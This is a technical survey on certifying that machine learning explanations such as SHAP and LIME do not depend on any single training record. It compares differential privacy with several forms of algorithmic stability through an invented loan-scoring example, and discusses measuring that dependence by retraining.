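# Certifying that an explanation of a machine learning model does not depend on any single training example: differential privacy and algorithmic stability

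## What an explanation is computed from, and what a certificate would promise

A machine learning model takes an input, such as a loan application, and returns an output, such as a credit score. Most modern models have too many parameters for anyone to tell from them why the model gave a particular output. Developers therefore run a second procedure, called an explanation method, on the trained model. It returns something a person can use, such as the features that most affected the output or a changed application that would have succeeded. Banks and hospitals give these explanations to customers, patients and regulators as the reasons for a decision.

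An explanation also depends on the data used to train the model. If one past borrower were removed from that data, the model would be slightly different, and the explanation might be too. Differential privacy and algorithmic stability are two mathematical ways to limit this dependence on a single training example, or record. Differential privacy limits how much the probability of any output can change when one record changes, while algorithmic stability limits how much the output itself can change. A certificate is a proved bound of either type on the change in an explanation, together with the conditions under which the proof holds.

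### The chain from data to explanation

Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026), in *SoK*, a review of privacy attacks that exploit explanations, write the whole computation in one line:

e(x) = φ(f_D, x; R)

Here D is the training data, f_D the resulting model, x the input, φ the explanation method, and R anything else the method uses, such as a reference dataset. The formula leaves out some steps at which a record can enter the computation.

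The first comes before training. A lender will usually rescale each feature by its average and spread, discard some features, and choose settings by trial. If the lender bases any of these steps on the records, each record has already influenced the prepared data or the settings. The learning algorithm then takes the prepared data and a random seed, which fixes the starting parameters and the order in which the algorithm visits the records. It adjusts the parameters to fit the data, and every record slightly affects the adjustment.

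Next, the explanation method runs on the model. If its reference dataset is a sample of the training data, a training record can also affect the explanation through that sample, even if the model would be the same without the record. Some methods return training records themselves as the explanation.

The input needs separate handling because the applicant may also be a past borrower whose loan is in D. Fel, Vigouroux and colleagues (2020) start from this case in *How Good is your Explanation?*, where the explanation for an image should hold up when that image is removed from the training set. The comparison keeps the input x fixed and removes only its copy from the training data. A certificate about training records therefore covers what the model learned from the applicant, but not what the explanation reveals about the application just submitted.

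### Kinds of explanation

A feature attribution gives each input feature a number for its contribution to one output. The simplest is the gradient, the rate at which the output changes with each feature. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) uses the toy model f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂ at the input (1, 1), where the gradient is (1, 1). This calculation uses only the model and the input, so a training record can affect the gradient only through its effect on the trained model.

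SHAP is an attribution method built on Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. It adds the features to the input in every possible order and averages the change in output that each one brings. A model cannot run with a feature missing, so SHAP fills the gaps with values from a reference dataset, called the background data. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes an applicant with a good payment history, low savings and a large loan. To measure how much the payment history contributes, SHAP compares the model's output using the applicant's own history with its output using histories from the background data.

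In the toy model, a single background row can change the attribution. With only (0, 0) as background, the attribution is (½, ½), and with only (1, 0) it is (0, 1). With both rows, it is the average of these two attributions, (¼, ¾). Deleting (1, 0) then changes the attribution back to (½, ½), even though the model is the same.

A row's weight in the average is one over the number of rows, so each row has less effect in a larger background. *An empirical study of the effect of background data size* (2022) found more stable SHAP values with larger backgrounds and suggested that users might even use the whole training set. Each record's weight would then be tiny, but every record would affect the explanation through the background as well as through the trained model. Choosing the background by hand can also change the explanation. For one simple linear model, *TrustyAI Explainability Toolkit*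 (2021) reports drastically different SHAP values when 100 random rows replace a row of zeros.

LIME, another attribution method, fits a small linear model around the input. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, set out how the default version for numerical tables works:

1. Cut each feature's range into four bins at the quartiles of the training data, and record the mean and variance of the data in each bin.
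2. Create artificial inputs by picking a bin at random for each feature and drawing a value from a normal distribution with that bin's mean and variance, cut off at the bin's edges.
3. Query the model on these inputs.
4. Fit a linear model to the answers, with more weight on artificial inputs that share more bins with the real one.

The explanation might be "a debt ratio between 0.2 and 0.35 lowered the score by 0.1". A training record affects it through the quartiles, means and variances as well as through the trained model. The bins, whose boundaries are the quartiles, matter most. Garreau and von Luxburg show that the explanation depends on the input only through the bins it falls into, and can be completely different on the other side of a boundary. A record that moves a quartile past the applicant's debt ratio could therefore change the explanation abruptly.

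Global feature importance gives one number per feature for the whole model. A common method averages each feature's absolute SHAP values over many people. If income receives 0.2, −0.1 and 0.3 for three applicants, its importance is 0.2. When those people come from the training data, a single record can affect the result through the trained model, the background data and the average.

A counterfactual explanation is a changed input that would have received a different decision, for example "the bank would have approved a loan of 8,000 instead of 10,000". It is usually called recourse when a person is meant to act on it. Some generators build counterfactuals partly from training data. RobX, one of the methods compared in *Robust to Which Model Change?* (Kostrzewa and Zięba, 2026), moves an unreliable candidate counterfactual towards a nearby training point with a favourable outcome.

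Other explanations point to training examples, as in "this refusal rests mainly on loans 4,017 and 88,250". The usual tool is the influence function, which approximates how a prediction would change if a given record were removed from the training data. *Natural Geometry of Robust Data Attribution* (2025) notes that removing a few examples can significantly alter the resulting rankings. A list of influential examples must also change whenever a record on it is removed from the data. *Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Allana, Kankanhalli and Dara, 2025) notes that showing data points to users can itself breach privacy.

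Finally, researchers in mechanistic interpretability look for features and circuits inside a neural network. A circuit is a small set of components responsible for one behaviour. A circuit for "crocodile" in an image classifier, for example, might contain filters for scales, teeth and long snouts. To find it, researchers run the network on a concept dataset of crocodile pictures, which serves as the reference dataset. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, argue that a circuit is an estimate from a finite sample, and found that resampling the inputs yields markedly different circuits. To guard against this, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, prove that certified decisions to include or exclude a component do not change under a stated number of insertions, deletions or substitutions in the concept dataset.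 The network stays fixed, so the guarantee covers reference data but not training data.

### Three properties that share the name "stability"

Much of the literature on "stable explanations" concerns small changes to the input. For example, two nearly identical applicants should receive nearly identical explanations. In *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022) quote the standard measure, due to Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, which is the largest value of ‖e_x − e_x′‖ / ‖x − x′‖ over inputs x′ close to x that receive the same prediction, where e_x is the explanation for x. Both explanations come from the same trained model, so the measure does not capture how an explanation would change if the training data changed.

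A different property is stability under the random seed. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, give a credit example with two correlated features, annual income and debt-to-income ratio. Across 20 trainings on the same data with different seeds, SHAP can rank income first in about half the runs and the ratio first in the other half. Explanation methods have random choices of their own. Hwang and colleagues kept a credit model fixed, drew 100 background rows afresh for each run, and found that the leading feature differed in 42.9% of comparisons between runs for one type of neural network. (Some of that variation may come from other sampling inside SHAP, which their seeds did not fully control.)

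A certificate concerns stability under changes to the training data, which is separate from stability under changes to the input or the random seed. Suppose the lender uses a linear model, whose score w·x is a weighted sum of the features, and fits the weights w with an algorithm that uses no randomness. The gradient is w for every applicant, so input stability is perfect, and there is no seed to vary. Yet w depends on every record, and one extreme loan may change it a lot. Differential privacy can instead give stability under changes to the training data without stability under changes to the seed. It adds randomness, so two runs on identical data may give visibly different explanations, even though the probability of each possible explanation hardly depends on any one record.

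The labels in published experiments do not always match these distinctions. In *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), a study of circuits in a small language model, the seed determines which prompts are analyzed, so variation across seeds is variation in the reference data.

### Reasons to want the guarantee

Privacy is the reason that best fits a one-record guarantee. In a membership inference attack, someone uses what a system releases to infer whether a given record was in the training data. If the data consist of loans in default, learning that a record was included is already damaging. Nine of the 25 attack studies that Oksuz and colleagues review use explanations to infer membership. The attacker has to tell whether the training data included the record, and differential privacy limits how well anyone can do that from what is released.

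People also want explanations that survive an update. A lender may retrain its model while an applicant is still paying down the debt cited in the last explanation. A one-record guarantee offers limited protection here, because an update can change many records at once. The smallest deletion that Kostrzewa and Zięba test is 1% of the training data, which would be 1,000 records for a lender with 100,000 loans. The random seed can change too. In their experiments, retraining on a bootstrap sample (a random redraw of the data with repeats) altered 4.9% of predictions on average, and changing only the seed altered 4.6%. A guarantee about the training data doesn't limit the changes caused by the seed unless it also accounts for the seed.

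Scientists have a related worry, that a finding may hold only in their sample. In *RoSHAP*, Xiang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained cancer classifiers on three different splits of a gene-expression dataset. All three scored perfectly on the test data, but their top three genes by SHAP differed, which makes these rankings a poor basis for choosing genes for expensive laboratory work. Insensitivity to one record is necessary here but not sufficient. Two independent samples of patients differ in nearly every record, and an explanation that reflects a bias throughout the dataset could easily pass a one-record test.

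The last reason is resistance to planted records. *RelShap* (2026) cites earlier work in which attackers substantially distorted SHAP explanations by manipulating the background data. A certificate limits how much one planted record can change an explanation, provided that it covers the reference dataset too. An attacker who can plant one record can often plant many, and the protection weakens as the number grows.

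### The loan example

We can compare methods on equal terms by using a single invented case. A lender trains a model on past loans and gives each new applicant a feature attribution.

- The training data are 100,000 past loans with 20 features each, one loan per borrower, so that removing a record removes a person.
- Every input has length at most 1, where length is the square root of the sum of the squared features. The lender scales the features with constants chosen in advance. Dividing by the largest income in the data would let one record affect everyone.
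- The attribution method compares each applicant with one fixed, public baseline that owes nothing to the loans. This closes the route through the reference dataset and leaves only the route through training.
- If an attribution vector comes out longer than 1, the lender shrinks it to length 1 and keeps its direction. Two explanations can then never lie more than 2 apart.
- The privacy parameters are ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.00001, and the share of loans that an average-case guarantee may leave out is α = 0.05.

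With differential privacy, the certificate would guarantee that, for any applicant, leaving any one of the 100,000 loans out of the data changes the probability of any explanation, or any set of explanations, by a factor of at most 1.65 (e^0.5), give or take 0.00001 in probability. If income had a 10% chance of topping the list with a certain loan in the data, its chance without that loan would be between about 6.1% and 16.5%.

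Average-case stability would mean that, for any applicant and for at least 95,000 of the 100,000 loans, leaving out that loan moves the attribution vector by no more than a stated tolerance τ. Worst-case stability would extend this to all 100,000 loans. The lender has to choose τ, and a value near 2 would guarantee almost nothing, because no two attribution vectors can be more than 2 apart. The average-case version also allows up to 5,000 borrowers to have a large effect on the explanation an applicant receives.

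Before anyone can rely on either sentence, it must also specify the explanation method and how many explanations the bound covers. *Position* (2026), a paper on medical image classifiers, argues that results from one attribution method cannot support a general claim of stability, so a bound for SHAP with this baseline would not carry over to LIME. The number of explanations matters because a lender that answers thousands of applicants releases thousands of results computed from the same loans.

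## Choosing a definition of not depending on one example

Every definition compares an explanation computed from the full data with one computed after a small change to the data. A(D, x, ξ) denotes the explanation that the lender's whole pipeline returns for applicant x after training on the loans D with random seed ξ, and D∖i denotes D without loan i. The definitions differ in which loans, applicants and seeds they cover.

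### Differential privacy

An explanation method is (ε, δ)-differentially private if this inequality holds for every pair of neighbouring datasets D and D′ and every set S of possible explanations:

Pr[A(D, x, ξ) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(D′, x, ξ) ∈ S] + δ

The inequality means that for any set of explanations, such as all those that put income first, changing one record can raise the chance of getting an explanation from that set to at most e^ε times its original value, plus δ. The chance comes from the seed alone, because the data and the applicant stay fixed. The inequality must also hold with D and D′ swapped, so it limits decreases as well as increases.

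The definition also limits how well membership inference can work. Let S be the set of explanations that lead an attacker to answer "this loan was in the data". The attacker's true-positive rate is then at most e^ε times the false-positive rate, plus δ (*lecture 7 composition*, slides from OpenDP, an open-source privacy software project). With the loan example's ε of 0.5, an attack that wrongly flags 1% of loans outside the data can correctly flag at most about 1.65% of the loans in it.

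If δ is too large, the definition can allow an explanation that exposes somebody's complete record. For example, a lender could "explain" a refusal by publishing one past loan, picked at random, and still satisfy the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 1/n, where n is the number of records. OpenDP therefore recommends a δ far below 1/n, ideally around 2^−50. The δ of 0.00001 in the loan example is exactly 1/100,000, which would allow this scheme, so a real lender should choose a much smaller value.

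The factor e^ε is hard to interpret when ε is large. It helps to ask how far one record can shift the average of a score that gives each explanation a number from 0 to 1, for example 1 if income comes first and 0 otherwise. The expected score can change by at most

(e^ε − 1 + 2δ)/(e^ε + 1)

*The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy* (Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath, 2013) gives this bound for the probability of any set S, and the proof is short. Let p and q be the probabilities of S under D and D′, with p the larger. The definition gives p ≤ e^ε q + δ when applied to S, and 1 − q ≤ e^ε(1 − p) + δ when applied to everything outside S with the datasets swapped. Adding the two inequalities and writing d for p − q gives 1 + d ≤ e^ε(1 − d) + 2δ, which rearranges to the bound on d. The bound also holds for expected scores, because an expected score is the average, over all thresholds t from 0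 to 1, of the probability that the score exceeds t, and each of those probabilities obeys the bound.

| ε | Factor e^ε | Largest change in an expected score between 0 and 1 | Largest move of the lender's expected attribution vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.11 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 1.65 | 0.24 | 0.49 |
| 1 | 2.72 | 0.46 | 0.92 |
| 2 | 7.39 | 0.76 | 1.52 |
| 4 | 54.6 | 0.964 | 1.93 |
| 8 | 2,981 | 0.999 | 1.999 |

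(A δ of 0.00001 makes no difference at this precision. The last column is twice the bound because the lender's vectors have length at most 1, so their component in any direction runs from −1 to 1, a range of 2.)

One loan could raise the chance that income comes first from 38% to 62% at ε = 0.5, and from 0.03% to 99.97% at ε = 8. At ε = 8, the certificate therefore guarantees almost nothing about the explanation a typical applicant sees. It still limits rare explanations, since a probability of one in a million could rise to at most about 0.3%.

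Zareian Jahromi, Haque and colleagues (2026) point out in *Picture the Epsilon* that a small shift in probabilities does not in turn prove differential privacy with δ = 0. In the random-loan scheme, for example, removing a loan shifts every probability by at most 1/n, but the chance of publishing that loan falls from 1/n to zero, and no finite factor e^ε can bound that change.

### Why private explanations must be random

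Suppose a pipeline without any randomness returns explanation a from D and a different explanation b from the neighbouring dataset D′. Let S contain only a. The definition then requires 1 ≤ e^ε · 0 + δ, so δ must be at least 1, and a δ of 1 permits anything. A deterministic explanation can therefore be differentially private with δ below 1 only if it never changes between neighbours. Since a chain of one-record changes connects any two datasets, such an explanation would ignore the data altogether. (If neighbours differ by replacement, it could still depend on the number of records.)

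Differential privacy only makes output distributions similar, so two training runs on the same data can still produce models that disagree. *Arbitrary Decisions are a Hidden Cost of Differentially Private Training* (Kulynych, Hsu and colleagues, 2023) calculates how often this happens in logistic regression when the developer adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each trained weight. For an input of length 1 whose score before noise is s, the decision is positive with probability p = Φ(s/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Two models trained on identical data then disagree on that input with probability 2p(1 − p).

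The same calculation applies to an explanation that gives the sign of a weight. If the weight on income is 0.1 before the noise and σ is 0.2, then p is 0.69, and two runs disagree about whether income helped or hurt 43% of the time. Stronger privacy needs more noise and so produces more disagreement. Kulynych and colleagues also found this on five real datasets with two other private training methods. The lender can't train several private models and keep the most accurate one under the original guarantee, because that choice uses the data again.

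### Worst-case, average-case and uniform stability

Stability definitions compare the explanations directly. Soloff, Barber and Willett (2024), in *Bagging Provides Assumption-free Stability*, define two versions for a model's numerical prediction. With an explanation in place of the prediction, a method is worst-case stable if, for every dataset D, every input x and every record i,

Pr_ξ[ ‖A(D, x, ξ) − A(D∖i, x, ξ)‖ > τ ] ≤ α

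It is average-case stable if, for every D and every x,

(1/n) · Σᵢ Pr_ξ[ ‖A(D, x, ξ) − A(D∖i, x, ξ)‖ > τ ] ≤ α

The bars ‖·‖ stand for the length of the difference, and Pr_ξ is the probability over the seed. In words, worst-case stability means that leaving out any record, even the most influential, moves the explanation by more than τ with probability at most α. Average-case stability means the same for a record picked at random. (Soloff and colleagues write ε and δ for τ and α, but those quantities have nothing to do with privacy.)

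If the pipeline uses no randomness, each probability is 0 or 1. Worst-case stability with any α below 1 then means that no record moves the explanation by more than τ, and average-case stability means that at most a share α of the records do. With randomness, the average-case α bounds an average over both records and seeds, so a value of 0.05 could mean that 5,000 of the 100,000 loans matter for every seed, or that every loan matters for one seed in twenty.

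Both formulas use the same seed before and after the removal, which isolates the effect of the record but leaves out the effect of a new seed. Kim and Barber (2022), in *Black-box tests for algorithmic stability*, also consider a version with independent seeds. That version is the right choice for a lender who retrains with a fresh seed and wants the explanation to still hold, but it is much harder to satisfy.

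Uniform stability is an older definition from learning theory, where it serves to bound the gap between a model's error on its training data and its error on new data. Bousquet and Elisseeff (2002), in *Stability and Generalization*, state it for deterministic algorithms and for the loss ℓ, which measures how wrong a model is on an example z. An algorithm has uniform stability β if, for every D, every record i and every possible z,

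|ℓ(f_D, z) − ℓ(f_{D∖i}, z)| ≤ β

This means that leaving out any one record changes the model's loss on any example by at most β. Replacing the loss with an explanation in this condition gives worst-case stability with τ = β and no exceptions.

A proof that bounds the change in the loss or the prediction does not necessarily bound the change in the explanation. Suppose removing one loan adds 0.001·sin(1000x₁) to the credit score, where x₁ is income. The score changes by at most 0.001 for every applicant, but its slope in x₁ changes by up to 1, so a gradient explanation can change a lot. SHAP with one fixed baseline is safer because each attribution is an average of differences between model outputs. If no output changes by more than 0.001, no attribution changes by more than 0.002, and the lender's vector of 20 attributions moves by at most 0.002 × √20, or about 0.009.

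Weaker definitions average over datasets too. Kim and Barber's main definition, for instance, applies to an algorithm together with a data distribution, and limits the chance that removing a record changes the prediction for a fresh input by more than the tolerance. It describes typical samples, so the lender's actual 100,000 loans could be an exception, particularly if someone has planted a record among them. Replicability, which *Stability is Stable* (2023) compares with differential privacy, is stricter in another way, because it requires two runs with the same seed on independent samples from the same distribution to give exactly the same output with high probability.

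### What implies what

Worst-case stability implies average-case stability, because the average of n probabilities that are each at most α is also at most α. Average-case stability does not imply worst-case stability. For example, a method might report income as a negative factor if the first loan in the file defaulted and as a positive factor otherwise. Removing any other loan changes nothing, so the method is average-case stable with τ = 0 and α = 1/n, but removing the first loan can reverse the explanation.

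Even worst-case stability does not imply privacy. Suppose the lender's pipeline is deterministic and no single loan changes any attribution vector by more than 0.000001. An attacker who knows the other 99,999 loans and the training procedure can compute the explanation with and without the remaining loan. If the lender publishes enough decimal places to distinguish the two, the attacker can check which one matches and learn whether that loan was in the training data.

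Privacy does not imply stability with a shared seed either. Suppose a method's seed is a fair coin flip. With an even number of loans, the method outputs "income" on heads and "debt ratio" on tails, and with an odd number it swaps the two. Each answer has probability one half on every dataset, so the method is perfectly private, with ε = 0 and δ = 0. Yet removing any one loan while keeping the same coin result changes the explanation.

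Differential privacy does provide worst-case stability for the expected explanation. By the table above, the lender's attribution vector, averaged over all seeds, moves by at most 0.49 at ε = 0.5. But an applicant receives a single draw, and if the lender averaged many private draws to approximate the expected vector, each draw would use up more of the privacy budget.

Another weakness of average-case stability is that, unlike worst-case stability, it does not limit how much a past borrower's record can affect the explanation of their own loan. Suppose an explanation method searches the training data for an exact copy of the application, and returns one vector if it finds a copy and the opposite vector if it does not. For any given applicant, at most one of the 100,000 loans can change the explanation, so the method is average-case stable with α = 0.00001. But any borrower who asks about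 their own loan gets an explanation that depends entirely on their record, and an attacker who submits a copy of someone's application learns whether that person is in the data. Soloff and colleagues note that, for predictions in general, average-case stability does not limit a record's effect on the prediction for that same record, even on average over all records.

### Removing a record or replacing it

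Removal fits a borrower who asks what would change if the lender had left their loan out. *Correlated Noise Mechanisms for Differentially Private Learning* (2025) attributes removal's popularity partly to the guarantee it offers people who might opt out of training. Replacement swaps one record for another, so the number of records stays fixed. It fits a borrower who wants to hide what their record contains but whose presence in the data is already known, perhaps because the lender trains on every loan it makes.

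A replacement is a removal followed by an addition, so a removal guarantee can be converted into a weaker replacement guarantee. Pradhan, Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Membership*, quote the rule that (ε, δ) under removal becomes (2ε, (1 + e^ε)δ) under replacement. In the loan example, ε rises from 0.5 to 1, δ rises to 0.000026, and the largest change in an expected score rises from 0.24 to 0.46. When they replaced one training record with a crafted one and attacked the resulting models, the leakage exceeded what the removal-based ε would allow but stayed within the ε computed for replacement. Most privacy libraries report the removal ε, so a lender that wants to protect the contents of records has to check which ε it is reading.

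The conversion does not work in the other direction. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology notes, in its glossary entry *bounded differential privacy*, that a method may publish the dataset's exact size under the replacement definition. Publishing the size alone would break the guarantee under the removal definition.

Bousquet and Elisseeff obtain the same doubling for uniform stability, from β for removal to 2β for replacement, and it also holds for worst-case stability but not for average-case stability. Suppose a backdoored method reverses its explanation whenever the data contain one bizarre loan. In any dataset, at most one removal changes the explanation, so the method has average-case stability under removal with α = 1/n. But replacing any record with the bizarre loan reverses the explanation. An average-case certificate stated for removal therefore does not protect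 against planted records.

### One record or everything from one person

In the loan example, each borrower has only one loan in the data. When borrowers can have more than one, the lender has to choose what counts as one unit. *Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation* (2026) defines user-level neighbours as datasets that differ in all the records of one user. This definition may still be ambiguous, because a joint mortgage belongs to two borrowers. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025) discusses the same difficulty with emails and chats, which can involve several people. Designers have little to help them make this choice, and *Centering Policy and Practice* (2024) calls for more detailed guidance.

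A record-level guarantee extends to k records by group privacy, with ε becoming kε and δ becoming δ(1 + e^ε + … + e^((k−1)ε)). The proof changes one record at a time and applies the definition at each step. If one borrower had five loans in the data, the lender's ε of 0.5 would become 2.5, its δ would become about 0.00017, and that person could shift an expected score by up to 0.85. For an update that changes 1,000 loans, kε is 500, which is too large to give a useful guarantee.

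General-purpose conversions like this are usually loose, as *Tight End-to-End Accounting for Differentially Private Synthetic Data* (2026) warns. It is better to analyse the particular algorithm with k records per person from the start or, as is usual practice, to keep only one record from each person.

For worst-case stability without exceptions, removing k records moves the explanation by at most kτ. This bound can stay useful for large groups because it grows linearly with k, whereas the differential privacy bound has kε in the exponent. With τ = 0.0005, removing 1,000 loans moves the lender's attribution by at most 0.5. Average-case stability gives no bound for groups. If two identical loans both support an explanation, removing one may leave it unchanged even if removing both would change it completely.

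### One explanation or many

An attacker can ask for many explanations and combine them. *Model Explanations with Differential Privacy* (Patel, Shokri and Zick, 2020) therefore applies the privacy definition to the whole sequence of explanations a system releases. It also gives separate guarantees for the training data and the data that the explanation method uses.

The basic rule, called composition, is that the parameters add up. If the lender computes k explanations from the loans with fresh noise each time, and each one is (ε, δ)-differentially private, then together they are (kε, kδ)-differentially private. A sharper rule holds for any extra δ′ above zero: the total ε is at most

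√(2k ln(1/δ′)) · ε + kε(e^ε − 1)/2

and the total δ is kδ + δ′. To stay within a total ε of 0.5 over 1,000 applicants, the lender could spend 0.0005 on each under the basic rule, or about 0.003 under the sharper one with δ′ = 0.00001. The lender avoids this cost if it trains the model itself with differential privacy, because explanations that use only the model are then post-processing.

With worst-case stability and no exceptions, each explanation stays within τ no matter how many the lender gives. Average-case stability weakens as the lender gives more explanations, because the definition applies to each applicant separately and the 5% of loans it exempts can differ from one applicant to the next. With twenty applicants, the exceptions can cover all 100,000 loans. Every explanation could then have a valid certificate even though every loan has a large effect on one of them.

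### Numbers, rankings and distances

Lenders often tell applicants only the main reasons for a refusal, in order, and a stable vector of attributions does not guarantee a stable order. Liang, Soloff and colleagues (2025), in *Assumption-free stability for ranking problems*, give the example of a vote split 51% to 49%, where a tiny change in the shares reverses the winner. If removing a loan moves the attribution vector by at most τ, it can change the gap between two features by at most √2·τ. With τ = 0.05, income at 0.31 and debt ratio at 0.30 could swap places, but features more than 0.071 apart would keep their order.

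How much this matters depends on what the applicant gets to see. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) reports experiments that cut numerical data into bins. In one setting, SHAP attributions moved by a median of about 5% of the total, which reordered features in the middle of the ranking but never changed the top.

One remedy is to include near-ties in the answer. *Building a stable classifier with the inflated argmax* (2024) does this for a single winner, and Liang and colleagues extend it to the top k items. Their method returns every item that some shift of less than τ in the attributions would put in the top k by a small margin. For the applicant above, with k = 1 and the other features far behind, it returns both income and debt ratio. If the attributions are average-case stable with (τ, α), then for all but a share α of the records, the lists with and without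 the record have at least k items in common. The applicant may get more than k items, and the guarantee covers only the overlap between the two lists.

If the attributions are differentially private, a ranking computed from them is too, with the same ε and δ, because ranking is post-processing. Differential privacy also doesn't require a distance between explanations, since it limits how much one training example can change the probability of any set of explanations.

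A stability certificate can be meaningless if it uses an unsuitable distance. The Euclidean length, which Liang and colleagues use for vectors of scores, limits each feature's change to τ and the sum of the absolute changes over 20 features to about 4.5τ. A lender might instead prove average-case stability for each feature separately, but with α = 0.05 the exceptions for 20 features could again cover all the loans. If an applicant's attribution vector is short, with length 0.02 for example, a change of 0.04 can reverse it and still satisfy τ = 0.05. A lender that shows applicants percentages of the total attribution should therefore measure the distance between those percentages.

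### Who needs which definition

| Who, and what they want | Definition | What the certificate must state |
|---|---|---|
| A past borrower who wants to hide that they are in the data | Differential privacy under removal | Total ε and δ over all explanations, covering all of the person's records |
| A past borrower whose presence is known, who wants to hide what their record contains | Differential privacy under replacement | The same, with ε computed for replacement |
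| An applicant who does not want the explanation to hinge on any one past loan | Worst-case stability | τ, the distance, and whether the seed stays the same |
| An applicant who receives only the top reasons | Worst-case stability, with near-ties included in the list | k, and the fact that only the overlap is guaranteed |
| A developer who wants to know that most records have little effect | Average-case stability | τ, α, and that α applies to each explanation separately |
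| An auditor concerned about planted records | Worst-case stability, or differential privacy with a small kε, under addition or replacement | The number of planted records, and whether the reference dataset is covered |
| A scientist who wants the same finding from a new sample | Replicability | The data distribution and the probability of a different result |
| A theorist who wants to bound a model's error on new data | Uniform stability of the loss | β and how it shrinks as the data grow |

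## Measuring the dependence by retraining, and why measurement does not certify

The most direct way to learn whether an explanation depends on one record is to remove the record, train again and compare. For the loan example, the procedure is:

1. Train the model on all 100,000 loans and compute the attribution vector for an applicant x.
2. Remove one loan and redo every step that used the data, including any feature selection and tuning.
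3. Train again with the same seed and explain the same x.
4. Measure the distance between the two attribution vectors.

Reusing the seed may not be enough to isolate the effect of the loan. With 99,999 loans instead of 100,000, the same seed can shuffle the data into a completely different order. The lender should therefore fix the order in advance and skip the missing loan. It should also train twice on the full data, because any difference between those two runs is noise that it would otherwise attribute to the loan.

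Testing every loan this way takes 100,000 retrainings, or about 69 days at one minute each. Explaining more applicants adds little time, because the same retrained models can be used for all of them. Most researchers instead remove many records at once, which takes less computation but measures the effect of removing the group, not each record.

### Folds, splits and bootstrap samples

Fel and colleagues removed a fifth of the data at a time instead of a single image. They divided each of four image datasets into five parts, called folds, and trained five classifiers per dataset, each without one fold. Each image was therefore in the training data of four classifiers and absent from that of the fifth. For each pair made up of one classifier trained on the image and the one trained without it, they computed the distance between the two explanations of the image as 1 − |ρ|, where ρ is the correlation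 between the two rankings of the pixels by importance.

They put a distance in the set S₌ if both classifiers labelled the image correctly and in S≠ if only one did. They then defined two scores:

MeGe = 1 / (1 + average distance in S₌)

ReCo = max over γ of [share of distances up to γ that belong to S₌ + share of distances above γ that belong to S≠ − 1]

MeGe, short for mean generalizability, is close to 1 when the explanations barely change. ReCo, or relative consistency, is 1 when some threshold γ perfectly separates the two sets, so that explanations are similar when both classifiers are right and different when only one is. MeGe is closer than ReCo to what a certificate bounds. A method that returned the same picture for every image would get a perfect MeGe but could not get a good ReCo.

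Fel and colleagues scored seven attribution methods and, on the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10, compared an ordinary network with 1-Lipschitz networks, whose output cannot change by more than the input does. Both kinds of network were about 78% accurate. ReCo was higher with the 1-Lipschitz networks for SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input (0.90, up from 0.15), and for the plain gradient (0.81, up from 0.15). It hardly changed for Grad-CAM, which uses the network's later layers to highlight regions of the image (0.64 to 0.67), and fell from 0.49 to 0.24 for its variant Grad-CAM++.

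They report that MeGe also rose for every method except Grad-CAM++, but the published MeGe values are hard to interpret because some step of the calculation must differ from the description. A distance of 1 − |ρ| is never more than 1, so MeGe can't be below 0.5, yet the paper gives 0.40 for the plain gradient and 0.36 for SmoothGrad on ImageNet, a large photograph collection.

Neither score gives much information about a single record. With 100,000 loans, each of the five models would train on 80,000, and any two would share only 60,000, so turning one training set into the other takes 20,000 replacements. If the attribution vector moved by 1 in total, at least one replacement must have moved it by at least 0.00005. A change of 1 between folds therefore rules out worst-case stability under replacement only for tolerances below 0.00005. A small change doesn't establish stability, because the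 effects of different loans can cancel.

In *Are machine learning interpretations reliable?*, Gan, Zikry and Allen (2025) ran a much larger study of global feature importance in tabular data. They split each dataset at random into training and test data 100 times, retrained each time, and compared the resulting feature rankings. One of their measures, average overlap, computes the share of features that two rankings have in common in their top one, top two and so on, then averages these shares. If one run ranks income, debt ratio and age in that order and another ranks debt ratio, income and age, the shares are 0, 1 and 1, and the average overlap is 0.67.

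The rankings were often unstable, and notably less stable than the predictions. Permutation importance, which measures how much a model's predictions worsen when a feature's values are shuffled, had an average overlap above 0.9 on one genomic dataset when used with a random forest. Every other method scored below 0.3 there. No method was the most stable on every dataset.

Gan and colleagues also found no association between a model's accuracy and the stability of its feature rankings. Within most datasets, the more accurate methods were no more stable than the others. One of the few exceptions was a dataset on which the neural networks failed at both. A lender therefore can't offer good test accuracy as evidence that its explanations are stable. (For methods that explain one prediction at a time, Gan and colleagues added up the attributions over the training set, so a new split changed the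 people in the sum as well as the model.)

A third design uses bootstrap samples of the same size as the original data. Xiang and colleagues refit the model on many such samples and computed SHAP values each time for the records left out of the sample. For each feature j, they added up the absolute SHAP values in each run and studied how this total varies. Their RoSHAP score is

RoSHAP_j = (1 − P₀) · m² / s

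where P₀ is the share of runs in which the total is zero, m is the median of the nonzero totals and s is the standard deviation. A feature scores well if it matters in most runs, matters a lot, and matters by a similar amount each time.

One test of the score used simulated data with 600 records and 1,000 features, only ten of which carried signal. A single SHAP run ranked the strongest of the ten 669th. With 1,000 bootstrap runs, RoSHAP ranked it first and placed eight of the ten in the top 12. Ten runs also placed eight in the top 12, which makes the method practical for small models. In an image experiment, most of the refitted models correctly recognized a ship, but the largest attribution was on the water in one run and on the ship in another.

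Xiang and colleagues justify using few runs by proving that a feature's total approximately follows a normal distribution. The proof assumes that the attributions of different records vary independently, which is doubtful because each refit changes the model for all records at once. The proof also requires that no small group of records dominate the variance, and they report that this condition fails on their 72-patient leukaemia dataset.

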